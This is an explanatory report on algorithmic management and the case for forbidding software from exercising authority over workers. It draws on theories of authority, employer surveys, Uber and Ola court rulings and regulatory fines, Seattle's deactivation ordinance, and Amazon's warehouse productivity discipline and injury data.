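# Forbidding AI systems from exercising authority over people

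## What authority is, and the steps from advice to dismissal

Algorithmic management is the use of software, with or without artificial intelligence (AI), to do all or part of a manager's work of assigning tasks and monitoring, evaluating and sanctioning people. The term first described digital labour platforms, which match drivers, couriers or freelancers with customers through an app or a website, but it now applies more widely. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), a report by Eurofound, the European Union's agency for living and working conditions, documents the practice in conventional workplaces, especially in finance, transport, and information and communications.

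In an employer survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, reported in *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 60% of managers say that algorithmic management software improves their decisions. Nearly two-thirds of managers who use it also see at least one problem with it. The most common, cited by 28%, is that it is unclear who is accountable for a wrong decision.

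A ban on AI authority would allow only humans to give certain instructions and impose certain penalties. Some existing laws require a human to make particular decisions. Others limit targets or schedules, whoever or whatever sets them, and a few bar AI systems from posts such as director or minister. A law that reserves decisions for humans has to define which of a system's outputs count as decisions and which are only advice, which is harder than it seems.

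### Authority, advice and plain power

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the account of authority from which much of the later debate starts. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, describes the problem as how anyone could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*, breaks Raz's answer into three claims:

- The preemption thesis: an authoritative instruction purports to replace the recipient's own judgement about what to do.
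- The dependence thesis: the instruction should rest on reasons that already apply to the recipient.
- The normal justification thesis: authority is justified to the extent that people do better, by the reasons they have, when they follow the instruction than when they follow their own judgement.

The preemption thesis separates authority from advice. A friend who mentions that a bridge may be icy gives a cyclist one more reason to weigh against the length of the detour, but a dispatcher who tells an employee to keep off the bridge expects the employee to stop weighing. From here on, "advice" means an output that the recipient may weigh and reject without penalty.

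Plain power works differently. A mugger threatens to hurt a victim who keeps their wallet, and the victim still weighs whether to hand it over, with the threat as an added reason. Owens, in *What is the problem with authority*, distinguishes obedience by its motive. A person obeys a command when they comply because of the obligation it creates by virtue of its source. Owens leaves open whether someone with authority must also have the right or the power to enforce it. For the state, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the notion of de facto authority, which exists where people generally obey because many of them believe the commands are rightful.

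None of these definitions quite fits a courier who takes instructions from an app. She may think the app has no right to tell her what to do, but comply because she needs the money. By Owens's test she is not obeying, so a ban that used that test would not change her situation. An employment contract gives the employer a right to instruct, and the employer can also penalize workers who don't follow the instructions. Authority here therefore means a standing power to give people instructions that they must follow whether or not they agree, with consequences for refusal.

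Raz's third claim bears on whether a ban is desirable. If dispatch software predicts traffic better than any courier, couriers who follow it will deliver faster and earn more, and on the normal justification thesis that counts in favour of its authority. The case for a ban would then weaken as the software improved. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) objects that such benefits are the wrong kind of reason for authority. An investor who would do better by copying a stranger's trades has a reason to copy them but no duty to obey the stranger. If Darwall is right, accuracy does not determine who may give orders. Raz's test also fits work poorly, because it compares following an instruction with following one's own judgement, whereas an employee's real alternative to the software is usually a human boss.

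### What a manager's authority consists of

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020), a review of research on algorithmic control, divides a manager's authority into direction, evaluation and discipline, following the labour scholar Edwards (1979). Direction means specifying what people must do, in what order, by when and how accurately. Evaluation means reviewing their work, correcting mistakes and identifying those who fall short. Discipline means punishing and rewarding people so that they comply with the direction.

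For each function, the review lists two ways employers use algorithms. They direct workers by restricting what they can do and recommending what they should do, evaluate them by recording and rating their behaviour, and discipline them by replacing and rewarding them. Counting rewards as discipline matters for any ban that covers only penalties, because an employer can withhold a bonus instead of imposing a fine.

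Machines directed people's work before computers existed. On the assembly line, the machinery set the pace and made it hard to walk away and talk to a colleague. Kellogg and colleagues call this technical control, and distinguish it from the bureaucratic control of the post-war firm, which worked through job descriptions, company rules and promotions. Algorithmic systems can be more comprehensive, faster, more interactive and more opaque than either. On the assembly line, a person still had to dismiss whoever fell behind, whereas one piece of software can now set the pace, measure the shortfall and lock the worker out.

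Some products already both direct workers and evaluate them. *SB 947* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on workplace software, describes a hotel system that sends housekeepers their next task in real time and reorders the list as guests check in. Another system sends security guards on patrols, checks that they complete tasks in order and alerts a supervisor when they are late or deviate.

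### A ladder of eight steps

Direction, evaluation and discipline are categories too broad for drafting a law, because each includes both trivial and serious acts. A finer scale has eight steps: inform, recommend, assign, schedule, score, warn, suspend and dismiss. A hypothetical courier who delivers meals by bicycle for a platform can illustrate each step.

The app first informs her that roadworks have closed a street. If she ignores the notice, she may lose five minutes to the roadworks, but the platform adds no penalty. Next the app recommends a route. If the platform pays her the same whichever way she rides and keeps no record of her choice, the route is advice, because she can refuse it without penalty.

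Then the app assigns her an order and gives her thirty seconds to accept it. If she declines, she loses the fee for that delivery and, if the platform counts refusals, some of the better orders later in the week. The app also schedules her shifts. If she turns down a Friday evening, she loses that evening's earnings and perhaps her place in the queue when the next shifts open.

An app may combine a worker's lateness, declined orders and customer ratings into a score. The score contains no instruction, but she cannot refuse it without leaving the platform. It may also be wrong. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a company whose AI cameras marked van drivers down when other cars cut them off, which made drivers miss a bonus.

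When her score drops below a threshold, the app warns her to improve within two weeks. Ignoring the warning has no immediate effect, but she may lose the job when the two weeks are up. Suspension then locks her out for, say, three days. She has nothing left to refuse. She can appeal, but she earns nothing while she waits. Finally, the platform closes her account, and she loses the work and the ratings she had built up. Suspending and closing a worker's platform account are both called deactivation.

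### When a recommendation is an order

A rule three steps further up the ladder can turn the suggested route from a recommendation into an order. In this version of the example, the platform pays for the length of the suggested route, however far the courier actually rides, and lowers her score each time she departs from it. She cannot see either change on her screen, where the wording is the same as before. But if she ignores the suggestion and rides further, she may not be paid for the extra distance, and her lower score brings worse orders, a later pick of shifts and eventually a warning.

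Penalties can be hidden in the same way. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026), an article on people who work through online platforms, describes sanctions that begin with restricted access to jobs, or to the better-paid ones, and progress to warnings and automatic deactivation. A platform can therefore punish a courier by withholding good orders, and she can't tell this from a slow evening.

So we can tell whether an output is advice or an order by looking at what the employer does when someone ignores it, whatever the wording on the screen. This distinction is hard to enforce. A platform accused of penalizing couriers who ignore its suggestions can reply that it gives the best orders to the most reliable couriers because customers want hot food, and the evidence for or against that claim is in the platform's own code and records.

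Many systems send their output to managers rather than workers. Software may, for example, recommend that a supervisor warn a courier. If he can look into her case and decline without trouble, the recommendation is advice and any warning is his own decision. If he must explain himself to a head office that tracks how often he overrides the system, the software has authority over him and, through him, over the courier.

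### How common each step is

The best evidence on employers comes from the OECD survey. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports that the polling company Ipsos carried it out between June and August 2024. Mid-level managers answered for 6,047 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States, all at workplaces of 20 or more people. The survey covered 15 uses of software, from allocating schedules to sanctioning poor performance. Eurofound asked employees instead, in its 2024 survey of working conditions. Evidence on the highest steps, up to dismissal, comes from a separate survey of almost 4,000 online platform workers in 15 EU countries. These workers are software developers, online teachers and people who do very small paid tasks, so the survey provides little direct evidence about couriers.

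| Step | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend, assign, schedule | Firms with any tool that instructs workers | US 90%, four European countries 69%, Japan 25% | OECD |
| Assign | EU employees whose tasks a program allocates | 18% | Eurofound |
| Schedule | EU employees whose hours a program sets | 10% | Eurofound |
| Score | Firms with any tool that evaluates workers | US 90%, four European countries 35%, Japan 11% | OECD |
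| Score | EU employees whose performance a program monitors | 19% | Eurofound |
| Warn | Online platform workers under a warning system | Over 40% | Eurofound |
| Warn, suspend, dismiss | Firms that use software to sanction poor performance | US 67%, four European countries 4%, Japan 1% | Stan |
| Suspend, dismiss | Online platform workers who face immediate suspension or termination for poor work | 20–27% | Eurofound |

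The figures for firms are much higher than those for employees because a firm counts as an adopter if it has one rota tool for one department, while employees answer only for themselves.

The gap in sanctions between American and European firms is the most striking result. The OECD puts the average for all six countries at 14%, which matches the separate figures if each country counts equally: (67 + 4 × 4 + 1) / 6 = 14. The survey counts tools that partly automate a manager's task as well as those that fully automate it, so the 67% includes firms where software drafts a warning that a manager then sends. Rewards narrow the contrast a little. Stan reports that 83% of American firms and 13% of European ones use software to reward good performance, and withholding a reward can have the same effect as a sanction.

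Stan's article attributes the gap to the law. The OECD's brief is more cautious, listing regulation, the attitudes of firms and workers, and the dialogue between them as possible reasons for low adoption. A single survey of six countries cannot show how much each of these contributes. The gap also extends beyond punishment. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a statement by the trade unions' advisory body at the OECD, highlights that 55% of American firms monitor workers' conversations, compared with 6% in Europe.

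EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion poll, in which 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap European companies used AI or algorithmic management and another 21% planned to. The figures for individual uses include 36% for performance monitoring and 30% for logistics, planning and staff scheduling. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) treats these as shares of the companies that already use such systems, which must be right because the figure for the most common use, customer service, is 47%, more than the 42% of companies using any system. About 15% of all the companies surveyed therefore use these systems to monitor performance.

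In the same poll, 90% of companies said that people make the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated. Employers reported these figures themselves, and a decision can count as a person's even if that person only clicked "confirm". American figures are higher but rest on weaker evidence. The unions and campaigners behind the Californian bill cite a 2025 poll by ResumeBuilder, a commercial résumé site. In that poll, 60% of managers said they used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those let it decide with no human input.

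If a ban is meant to protect health, dismissal may be the wrong step to start with. Of the three functions that Eurofound examined, performance monitoring had the most consistent link with poor health and well-being, and it was associated with more exhaustion among people whose jobs were already strained. Automated task allocation neither eased nor worsened the effects of strain. These are associations in survey data, and harder jobs may attract more monitoring. Still, they suggest starting with the scoring of workers, which a law about dismissals would not cover.

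### Software that is not AI

Much of this software contains no AI, so a law on AI covers only some of it. The OECD notes that the tools in its survey are "not necessarily AI-powered". In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) criticize the EU's AI Act because its duties for high-risk workplace systems do not cover tools outside its definition of AI.

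A delivery platform might close every account whose average rating over the last hundred deliveries is below 4.6. That rule takes one line of ordinary code, and a clerk could apply it by hand. It ends a courier's work just as a neural network's decision would, but a ban worded for AI would not cover it. Such a ban might make matters worse by giving employers a reason to replace a model that takes account of bad weather with a fixed cut-off that ignores such conditions.

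Drafters can avoid this by describing what the software does to people, and some already partly do. California's definition of an automated decision system, for example, covers statistical modelling and data analytics as well as machine learning. Drafters can just as easily make a definition too broad. The OECD's definition of algorithmic management covers collecting data about workers even if nobody processes the data, so a ban that used it would outlaw electronic time clocks.

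## Ride-hailing: dispatch, pay and account closure at Uber and Ola

Uber's app offers passengers' trips to people who drive their own cars, and Ola, an Indian competitor, ran a similar service. In London, Uber closed the accounts of drivers whose average rating stayed below 4.4 out of 5. Drivers for both companies have taken them to court and used data protection law to obtain their own records, so outsiders know more about these systems than about most software that manages people.

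### From trip offer to closed account

The fullest account of Uber's app comes from a claim by two London drivers, Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, for the minimum wage and paid holiday. An employment tribunal heard the evidence in 2016, and Lord Leggatt (2021) summarized its findings for the UK Supreme Court in *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others*. Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, studied mostly American drivers slightly earlier. They collected about 1,350 items from five online drivers' forums over nine months, and they interviewed seven drivers. People who post on such forums may have stronger opinions or worse experiences than other drivers, so the study can't be used to estimate how common any complaint was, but it documents the rules and messages Uber sent.

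When a passenger in London asked for a ride, the app offered it to the nearest driver who was logged in. He had ten seconds to accept. He saw the passenger's first name and rating, but learned the destination only at pick-up. Declining cost him the fare and lowered his acceptance rate. If that rate fell below 80%, he received warnings, and if he then declined three trips in a row, the app logged him off for ten minutes. One of Uber's internal documents called the log-off a "penalty". Drivers who cancelled accepted trips faced a similar sequence. On the ladder, the trip offer is an assignment, and a driver who keeps refusing moves up to a warning and then a very short suspension.

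Because the app hid the destination, drivers could not tell which trips were worth refusing. One driver in North Carolina told Rosenblat and Stark that he might drive for 15 minutes to carry someone half a mile. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare was $5, of which the driver kept at most $3.20 before petrol and other costs. But hiding destinations can also stop drivers from avoiding passengers who are going to particular neighbourhoods.

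Once the passenger was in the car, the app recommended a route. The driver could ignore it, but Uber could cut his pay if the passenger complained. A driver near Austin, Texas, lost about half a fare this way. He got the money back after sending Uber dashcam footage of the passenger directing him turn by turn.

Uber let drivers log on and off as they liked. In the United States, however, it offered some drivers a guaranteed hourly income only if they accepted 90% of requests, completed a trip every hour and stayed online for at least 50 minutes of each hour. Through the app, Uber also told drivers who were about to log off that demand was high and urged them to continue. This was advice, because drivers who ignored it lost only the fares they might have earned.

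After each trip the passenger rated the driver from 1 to 5. A London driver with at least 200 trips and an average below 4.4 went through a series of "quality interventions", and if the average didn't recover, Uber closed his account. American drivers needed an average of about 4.6. Leggatt contrasts these ratings with those on hotel booking sites, which help customers choose. Uber's passengers can't choose between drivers, so the company uses the ratings only to manage the drivers.

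A driver suspected of fraud can lose work much faster than one with a poor rating. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber suspended accounts when its systems flagged drivers for taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they did not intend to complete.

### Pay after Uber dropped the fixed formula

The ladder has no step for setting pay, but pay determines how much a driver loses by refusing a trip. In Britain, Uber originally calculated fares from time and distance and kept 20% of each fare, later 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and across the country by that summer. The company now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for every trip, using the location, the time, the likelihood of a cancellation, and other factors it does not disclose. Drivers see their pay upfront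 and can accept or decline the trip, but they cannot see what the passenger pays.

In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers between 2016 and 2024 to measure how pay changed. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps platform workers request the data companies hold about them.

Drivers' pay for each hour they were logged in and available fell 14% after adjusting for inflation, from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. Drivers paid for fuel, insurance and maintenance out of that. Uber prefers to count only the time spent driving to a passenger or carrying one, and on that measure pay fell 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91. Most of the loss therefore came from longer unpaid waiting. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for their next trip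 than carrying passengers.

Uber's mean share of fares remained at 25%, which supports its claim that its share has stayed stable, but the median rose to 29%. Uber took more than half the fare on some trips, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Its share was largest on the most expensive trips. The amount Uber kept per hour of driving, after paying the driver, rose by 38%, though some of that may be inflation.

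After the change, 93 of the 114 drivers for whom Binns and colleagues had data covering both years earned less per hour, and 21 earned more. Pay also became harder to predict from experience. A statistical model trained on trips from 2021 explained 84% of the variation in pay in 2022, but one trained on 2022 predicted 2023 pay less accurately than using the average every time would have. A model trained on 2023 then explained 89% of the variation in 2024. The new system therefore follows regular patterns, which drivers may gradually learn, but their knowledge of the old one had become much less useful.

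The study can't establish that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Its participants volunteered from among roughly 100,000 drivers in Britain, and those who had already had trouble with Uber may have been more likely to sign up. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed over the same period. Drivers in the researchers' workshop blamed the longer waits on an influx of new drivers, which would have cut their earnings under the old formula too.

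Some drivers suspected that turning down offers brought them fewer offers later. After two refusals, one reasoned, "Oh I'd better accept whether it suits me or not". Drivers whose pay held up did tend to accept a slightly larger share of trips. This could be because Uber favoured drivers who accepted more, or because drivers who received better offers had less reason to decline.

### The Amsterdam rulings

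Uber closed the accounts of four drivers, three based in Britain and one in Portugal, after accusing them of fraud. They sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. In two linked cases, other British drivers sought information about how Uber and Ola assigned trips, set pay and scored them. All three cases relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that restricts solely automated decisions that seriously affect people and entitles them to an explanation.

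Uber replied that humans had made the decisions. According to a summary by the law firm De Clercq, Uber said that software flagged possible fraud, a specialist team investigated using internal protocols and its own experience, and Uber closed an account only if two team members agreed. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as meaningful human involvement.

The Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. It found that the staff's part was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court (2023), the barristers' chambers of one of the drivers' lawyers. According to WageIndicator's summary of the judgment, *April 2023*, the staff had no personal contact with the drivers and did not hear their side, and Uber gave no examples of its team talking to a driver before deciding. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, genuine intervention requires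 someone with the authority to change the decision.

Under this reasoning, even if two employees studied each file carefully, a company that keeps no record of their work will struggle to prove it. The finding also depended on the individual case, as the court held that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers but found insufficient proof for the fourth.

The courts also disagreed about decisions less severe than closing an account. In 2021 the District Court found that Ola had made entirely automated deductions from one driver's earnings (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021), but it did not treat Ola's profiles of drivers or its assignment of trips as automated decisions of the kind the law covers (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). The Court of Appeal found that many more decisions met the test, including assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, scoring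 their probability of fraud and closing accounts over suspected fraud, according to an article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

The court considered all of a driver's trips together to explain why pricing counted, since no single trip price has a serious effect on a driver's life. It described Uber's pricing as "successive decisions, each with financial consequences", according to a press release from the drivers' group that the AI Incident Database reposted. A ban on AI authority that covered only decisions with a large immediate effect would leave out dispatch and pay, although together they determine how much a driver earns. But no company could have a person review every trip offer within ten seconds.

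According to the drivers' union, the ADCU, the court ordered Uber to disclose the factors behind its decisions and the weight of each, so that drivers could challenge account closures. Ola had to explain how it used earnings profiles and fraud scores. The court also rejected trade secrecy as a ground for withholding information that drivers needed to understand the decisions. Uber did not comply in full, and in October 2023 the court imposed a penalty of €584,000. Eurofound (2023) records that a further €4,000 was accruing each day.

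### Two regulators and two kinds of closure

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber almost €825 million for automatically suspending and closing accounts between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a French complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection regulator, reports that no human was involved when Uber temporarily suspended accounts for suspected fraud, or when it suspended or permanently closed them for low ratings. The Amsterdam case, by contrast, had been about whether two employees' involvement was enough.

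Uber is appealing the fine. It denies ever automating permanent closures, and told Reuters fraud suspensions were usually brief. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had closed only 126 accounts in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out drivers suspended over suspected fraud, so it doesn't measure how many people lost income. In a statement reported in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company said it had abandoned the policies years ago and now offers human review and appeals.

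A delivery case from Italy shows what can happen when no person reviews an account closure. In 2022 a courier died in an accident while working for Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery platform Glovo. The company's system then deactivated the courier's account and sent the courier a closure message. The Italian data protection authority opened an investigation on its own initiative, inspected the company in December 2022 and again in 2023, and fined it €5 million in November 2024 for breaches affecting more than 35,000 couriers (Garante Privacy 2024). One breach was the use of standardized messages when blocking or deactivating accounts (Eurofound 2024). The fine also covered many other breaches, including sharing location data with third parties even when couriers were not working, so its size is weak evidence of how seriously the regulator took the messages. The authority had already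 fined the company in 2021 for similar breaches.

### Seattle's limits on deactivation

A 2023 Seattle ordinance restricts the reasons for deactivation. Judge Clifton (2026), in *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle*, describes it as a ban on "unwarranted deactivations" by companies whose platforms let customers hire temporary workers such as delivery drivers. Companies cannot deactivate a worker over a score based solely on aggregate customer ratings, as Courthouse News' *Uber, Instacart fail in bid to block Seattle gig worker protections* reports. A company that automatically closed accounts at an average rating of 4.4 would break this rule even if an employee confirmed each closure, whereas the Amsterdam judgment depended on how much the employees did.

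The ordinance also requires companies to notify workers before most deactivations, give them the records that support the decision and provide an internal process for challenging it. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards describes these requirements in a bulletin, *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge*. They address two of the problems in Amsterdam, where Uber's staff had not heard the drivers and the drivers had to sue for information. According to the office's *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*, the law took effect on 1 January 2025, and detailed rules followed that June. Companies must also send the city certain records every quarter, which gives it some evidence that doesn't depend on workers coming forward.

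Uber and the grocery delivery company Instacart challenged the law as a restriction on free speech and asked for an injunction while the case continued. A district court refused, and in March 2026 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal. The majority held that the ordinance regulates conduct rather than speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber, Instacart Lose Appeal to Block Seattle Gig Worker Law* (2026). The companies then asked the court to reconsider. *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling* (Morse, 2026) reported in June that the city was opposing the request.

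### Fraud and the freedom to log off

The platforms' first defence of automatic action is that they must act quickly against fraud on a large scale. A driver who accepts trips without meaning to complete them leaves a passenger waiting each time, and a company with 100,000 drivers in one country can't investigate every suspicion before it acts. This is a good argument for short suspensions but a much weaker one for permanent closures. Uber said that two specialists had to agree before it closed an account for fraud, so there was time to ask the driver for an explanation. The argument hardly applies to low ratings, because an average over hundreds of trips rarely requires urgent action. If Uber suspects that a driver has inflated a fare, it could withhold the disputed money and let him keep working while someone checks.

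Their second defence is that drivers can log off whenever they like. Leggatt accepted that drivers were free to choose when, where and how much to work, and to work for Uber's competitors. This is a real freedom that most employees lack.

It does not follow that the app has no authority over a driver who is logged on. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the tribunal's decision that Uber's drivers were "workers", a British legal category with rights to the minimum wage and paid holiday, and Leggatt emphasized five findings:

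- Uber fixed the drivers' pay.
- It dictated the terms of their contracts.
- Once they had logged on, it restricted their choice of trips by hiding destinations and penalizing refusals.
- It controlled how they did the work, above all through ratings.
- It kept them from building any relationship with passengers that could outlast the ride.

Uber argued that it penalized refusals because they delayed passengers. Leggatt accepted that they caused delays, but held that a good commercial reason for a system of control does not make drivers any less subordinate. Logging drivers off for ten minutes had much the same economic effect as docking an employee's pay. In practice, drivers could earn more only by working longer hours while meeting Uber's standards.

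The judgment is strong evidence that drivers work under authority in the sense used here, but it gives less support to a ban on AI authority in particular. A human dispatcher who enforced the same ten-second window and the same 4.4 cut-off would have controlled the drivers just as much. The judgment gave drivers rights against Uber, but this remedy has been only partly effective. The court held that drivers were working whenever they were logged on in their licensed area and willing to accept trips, yet Binns and colleagues found that Uber still pays them only for driving to and carrying passengers.

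## Warehouse targets and shift schedules set by software

Amazon's warehouse workers scan each item they shelve, pick or pack. The company uses the scans to track goods and to measure how fast each person works and how long they stop. It disciplines workers based on both measures. These workers are employees, so nobody disputes that Amazon may give them orders, whereas Uber disputed that it had this authority over its drivers. People disagree about how much of the discipline the software carries out and whether workers can keep up without getting hurt.

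### From scans to warnings

Amazon calls the number of items a worker handles per hour the "rate". *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's labour (HELP) committee under Bernie Sanders, lists rates that workers described in interviews, including up to 350 items an hour for shelving goods, 450 for picking them and 600 for sealing small items in envelopes. At 600 an hour, a packer finishes one item every six seconds, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour's break.

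Amazon bases its targets on how fast its employees already work. It told members of Congress that it sets each target at the 25th percentile, so that three-quarters of employees already meet it, and typically adjusts it at least every three months, according to Senator Warren's office (2020). Amazon argues that this makes the targets achievable, but workers who speed up to avoid a warning also raise the next target. The Senate HELP Committee found that Amazon may also discipline the slowest 5% of workers doing the same job at the same site, and some workers will always fall in that group, however fast the warehouse works. In 2020 Amazon did so only if they also worked at half the expected rate or less, and the company says it rarely dismisses anyone this way.

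The other measure is "time off task". Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* (2023), internal rules for the JFK8 warehouse in New York, explain how managers there used it. The software added up every gap of five minutes or more in a worker's activity. After subtracting breaks and team meetings, managers applied these thresholds:

| Minutes off task in one day | No earlier warning | After a first written warning | After a final written warning |
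|---|---|---|---|
| 30–59 | First written warning | Final written warning | Dismissal |
| 60–119 | Final written warning | Final written warning | Dismissal |
| 120 or more | Dismissal | Dismissal | Dismissal |

Warnings counted for 12 months. A worker with four eight-minute gaps in a shift had 32 minutes off task, and three such days in a year were enough for dismissal, although they totaled only 96 minutes.

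People took part at every stage. Each shift, a manager used the tool to find the worker with the most time off task and asked that worker for an explanation. The manager then deducted any time lost to genuine obstacles, such as tracking faults. Human resources staff had to approve the warning. Employees with at least 90 days' service could appeal certain sanctions to the site leader or to a panel made up mostly of co-workers, but agency workers could not.

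A case from December 2023 shows how little a manager's discretion can achieve. An Amazon employee in Washington state had 48 minutes of idle time and explained that he had needed the toilet several times. According to records that Amazon gave the Senate HELP Committee, his manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back in a warehouse of about a million square feet. The remaining 34 minutes were still over the limit, and he received a written warning.

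Small lapses could also bring a reprimand. Reuters' *Behind Amazon's 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) describes a worker in Carteret, New Jersey, who had beaten his target for weeks. When his rate fell to 164 items an hour, below the target of about 175, management warned that he could lose his job. Another worker at the site received a reprimand at 2:57 a.m. for six minutes off task during the same shift.

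The managers work under similar pressure. In at least several warehouses, an internal program lists the checks that junior managers must make each shift, and they have to question the slowest workers. One junior manager told the Senate HELP Committee that her own managers confronted her if she skipped these tasks. The software has authority over these managers too, by the test used earlier for the supervisor who must justify each override to head office.

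### The Baltimore dismissals

In September 2018, a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) about a worker's complaint over his dismissal. The NLRB is the US agency that handles complaints of unfair treatment of workers who organize or act together. Lecher (2019) published the letter's contents in the technology magazine The Verge, in *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'*. The lawyer wrote that Amazon's system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". She also wrote that Amazon had dismissed "hundreds" of people at one Baltimore warehouse for low productivity between August 2017 and September 2018.

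Amazon said it had dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers. Slashdot's *Amazon's Algorithm Automatically Fires Inefficient Warehouse Workers* reposts a passage of the article that puts the site's full-time staff at about 2,500 in 2019, so Amazon dismissed about 12% of the workforce in a little over a year. Business Insider reported that Amazon also said it was dismissing fewer people than before.

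Amazon denied that software fired anyone and told The Verge that supervisors could override the process. According to KUOW, a Seattle radio station, in *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, the company also said that its own lawyer had been wrong about the system's power to decide and that it was trying to correct the record with the National Labor Relations Board. In the same report, the lawyer's letter is described as saying that managers stopped a warning when a worker had a good explanation for being away from the workstation, but that dismissal after several warnings was automatic.

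The lawyer had a reason to stress automation. The docket of a Baltimore case that fits the letter's date, NLRB's *Amazon, Inc* (2018), lists an allegation of retaliation. A supervisor who had no say in a dismissal could hardly have used it to retaliate. Once the letter became public, Amazon had a reason to play down automation. The NLRB approved the withdrawal of the charge nine days after the letter's date, so it probably never had to decide which account was right.

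Both accounts may be partly true. This would be the case if the software generates termination paperwork without a supervisor's input, and supervisors can stop a termination but rarely do. The number of overrides would show how much the humans contributed, but neither the letter nor the denial includes it.

### What Amazon has changed

Amazon stopped monitoring work rates in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and soon afterwards paused discipline for slow work. It resumed that discipline in October 2020 for the slowest 3% of workers, down from 5%, but has since confirmed to the Senate HELP Committee that it returned to 5%. An internal team found that managers had issued more warnings for behaviour, attendance and safety during the pause. A ban on one kind of automated sanction could likewise lead managers to issue more sanctions of other kinds if they remain under pressure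 to discipline people.

The company has also redefined time off task. In 2020 it began counting after five unplanned minutes between scans. By 2024 it applied the term only to workers with more than an hour of "unknown idle time" in a shift. The new definition did not protect the man who needed the toilet, who received his warning for 34 minutes of unknown idle time.

Amazon also uses this approach in Canada. PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon's Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan* quotes an internal guide that sets targets by the same 75% rule. The 5% of workers with the most errors become eligible for written warnings. The third warning is final, after which the process can "progress to termination".

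### Speed and injuries

Amazon's US warehouses recorded 6.54 injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2023. The Senate HELP Committee compares this with 4.8 for all US warehouses, and calculates that Amazon's rate was nearly double that of other companies' warehouses in each year from 2017 to 2023.

Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have more than 1,000 employees, which recorded 5.4 injuries per 100 workers. It says the buildings in its comparison have 1,400 employees on average. But Amazon ran 168 of the country's 255 warehouses of that size and employed almost 80% of the people in them, so the benchmark largely reflects its own injury rate. Amazon also points out that its injury rate fell 28% between 2019 and 2023 while deliveries became faster, and it attributes the faster deliveries to storing goods closer to customers. The injury rate did fall, but 2019 was an unusually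 bad year.

Comparing companies can't show that targets cause injuries, because their work and injury reporting may also differ. Amazon's own research comes closer. In 2020 an internal project called Soteria examined why injuries in the early months of the pandemic were 40% below 2019 levels. It covered about 423,000 workers over 28 weeks and tested 42 possible influences, including customer demand, the weight people lifted and disciplinary warnings.

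Soteria found that the pause in speed-related discipline had helped reduce injuries. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slow work. The team suspected that stress and fear of dismissal were responsible. It also estimated that each additional 15 hours of flexible time off lowered an average full-time employee's likelihood of reporting an injury by 15%. It asked to keep the pause while it kept studying the link, but Amazon's leadership refused. According to one of the project's reports, leaders wanted measures that would reduce injuries without lowering productivity or delaying deliveries.

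The doubling after a warning is suggestive, but the injuries may have led to the warnings. Someone whose back already hurts may slow down, receive a warning for it and report the injury only later.

A second Amazon team reviewed Soteria's data in 2022 and, contrary to Soteria, found that people who worked faster had fewer injuries. It suggested that some workers were both slower and more prone to injury, which it called "frailty". Amazon relies on this review when it calls Soteria flawed, and says it never used the project's paper. But the review also has a weakness. The team could not follow individuals over time, so its slow workers included people who had slowed down because they were hurt. It also had no data on targets, so it could not test whether demanding targets cause injuries, and it acknowledged that a high target might make people rush and injure themselves.

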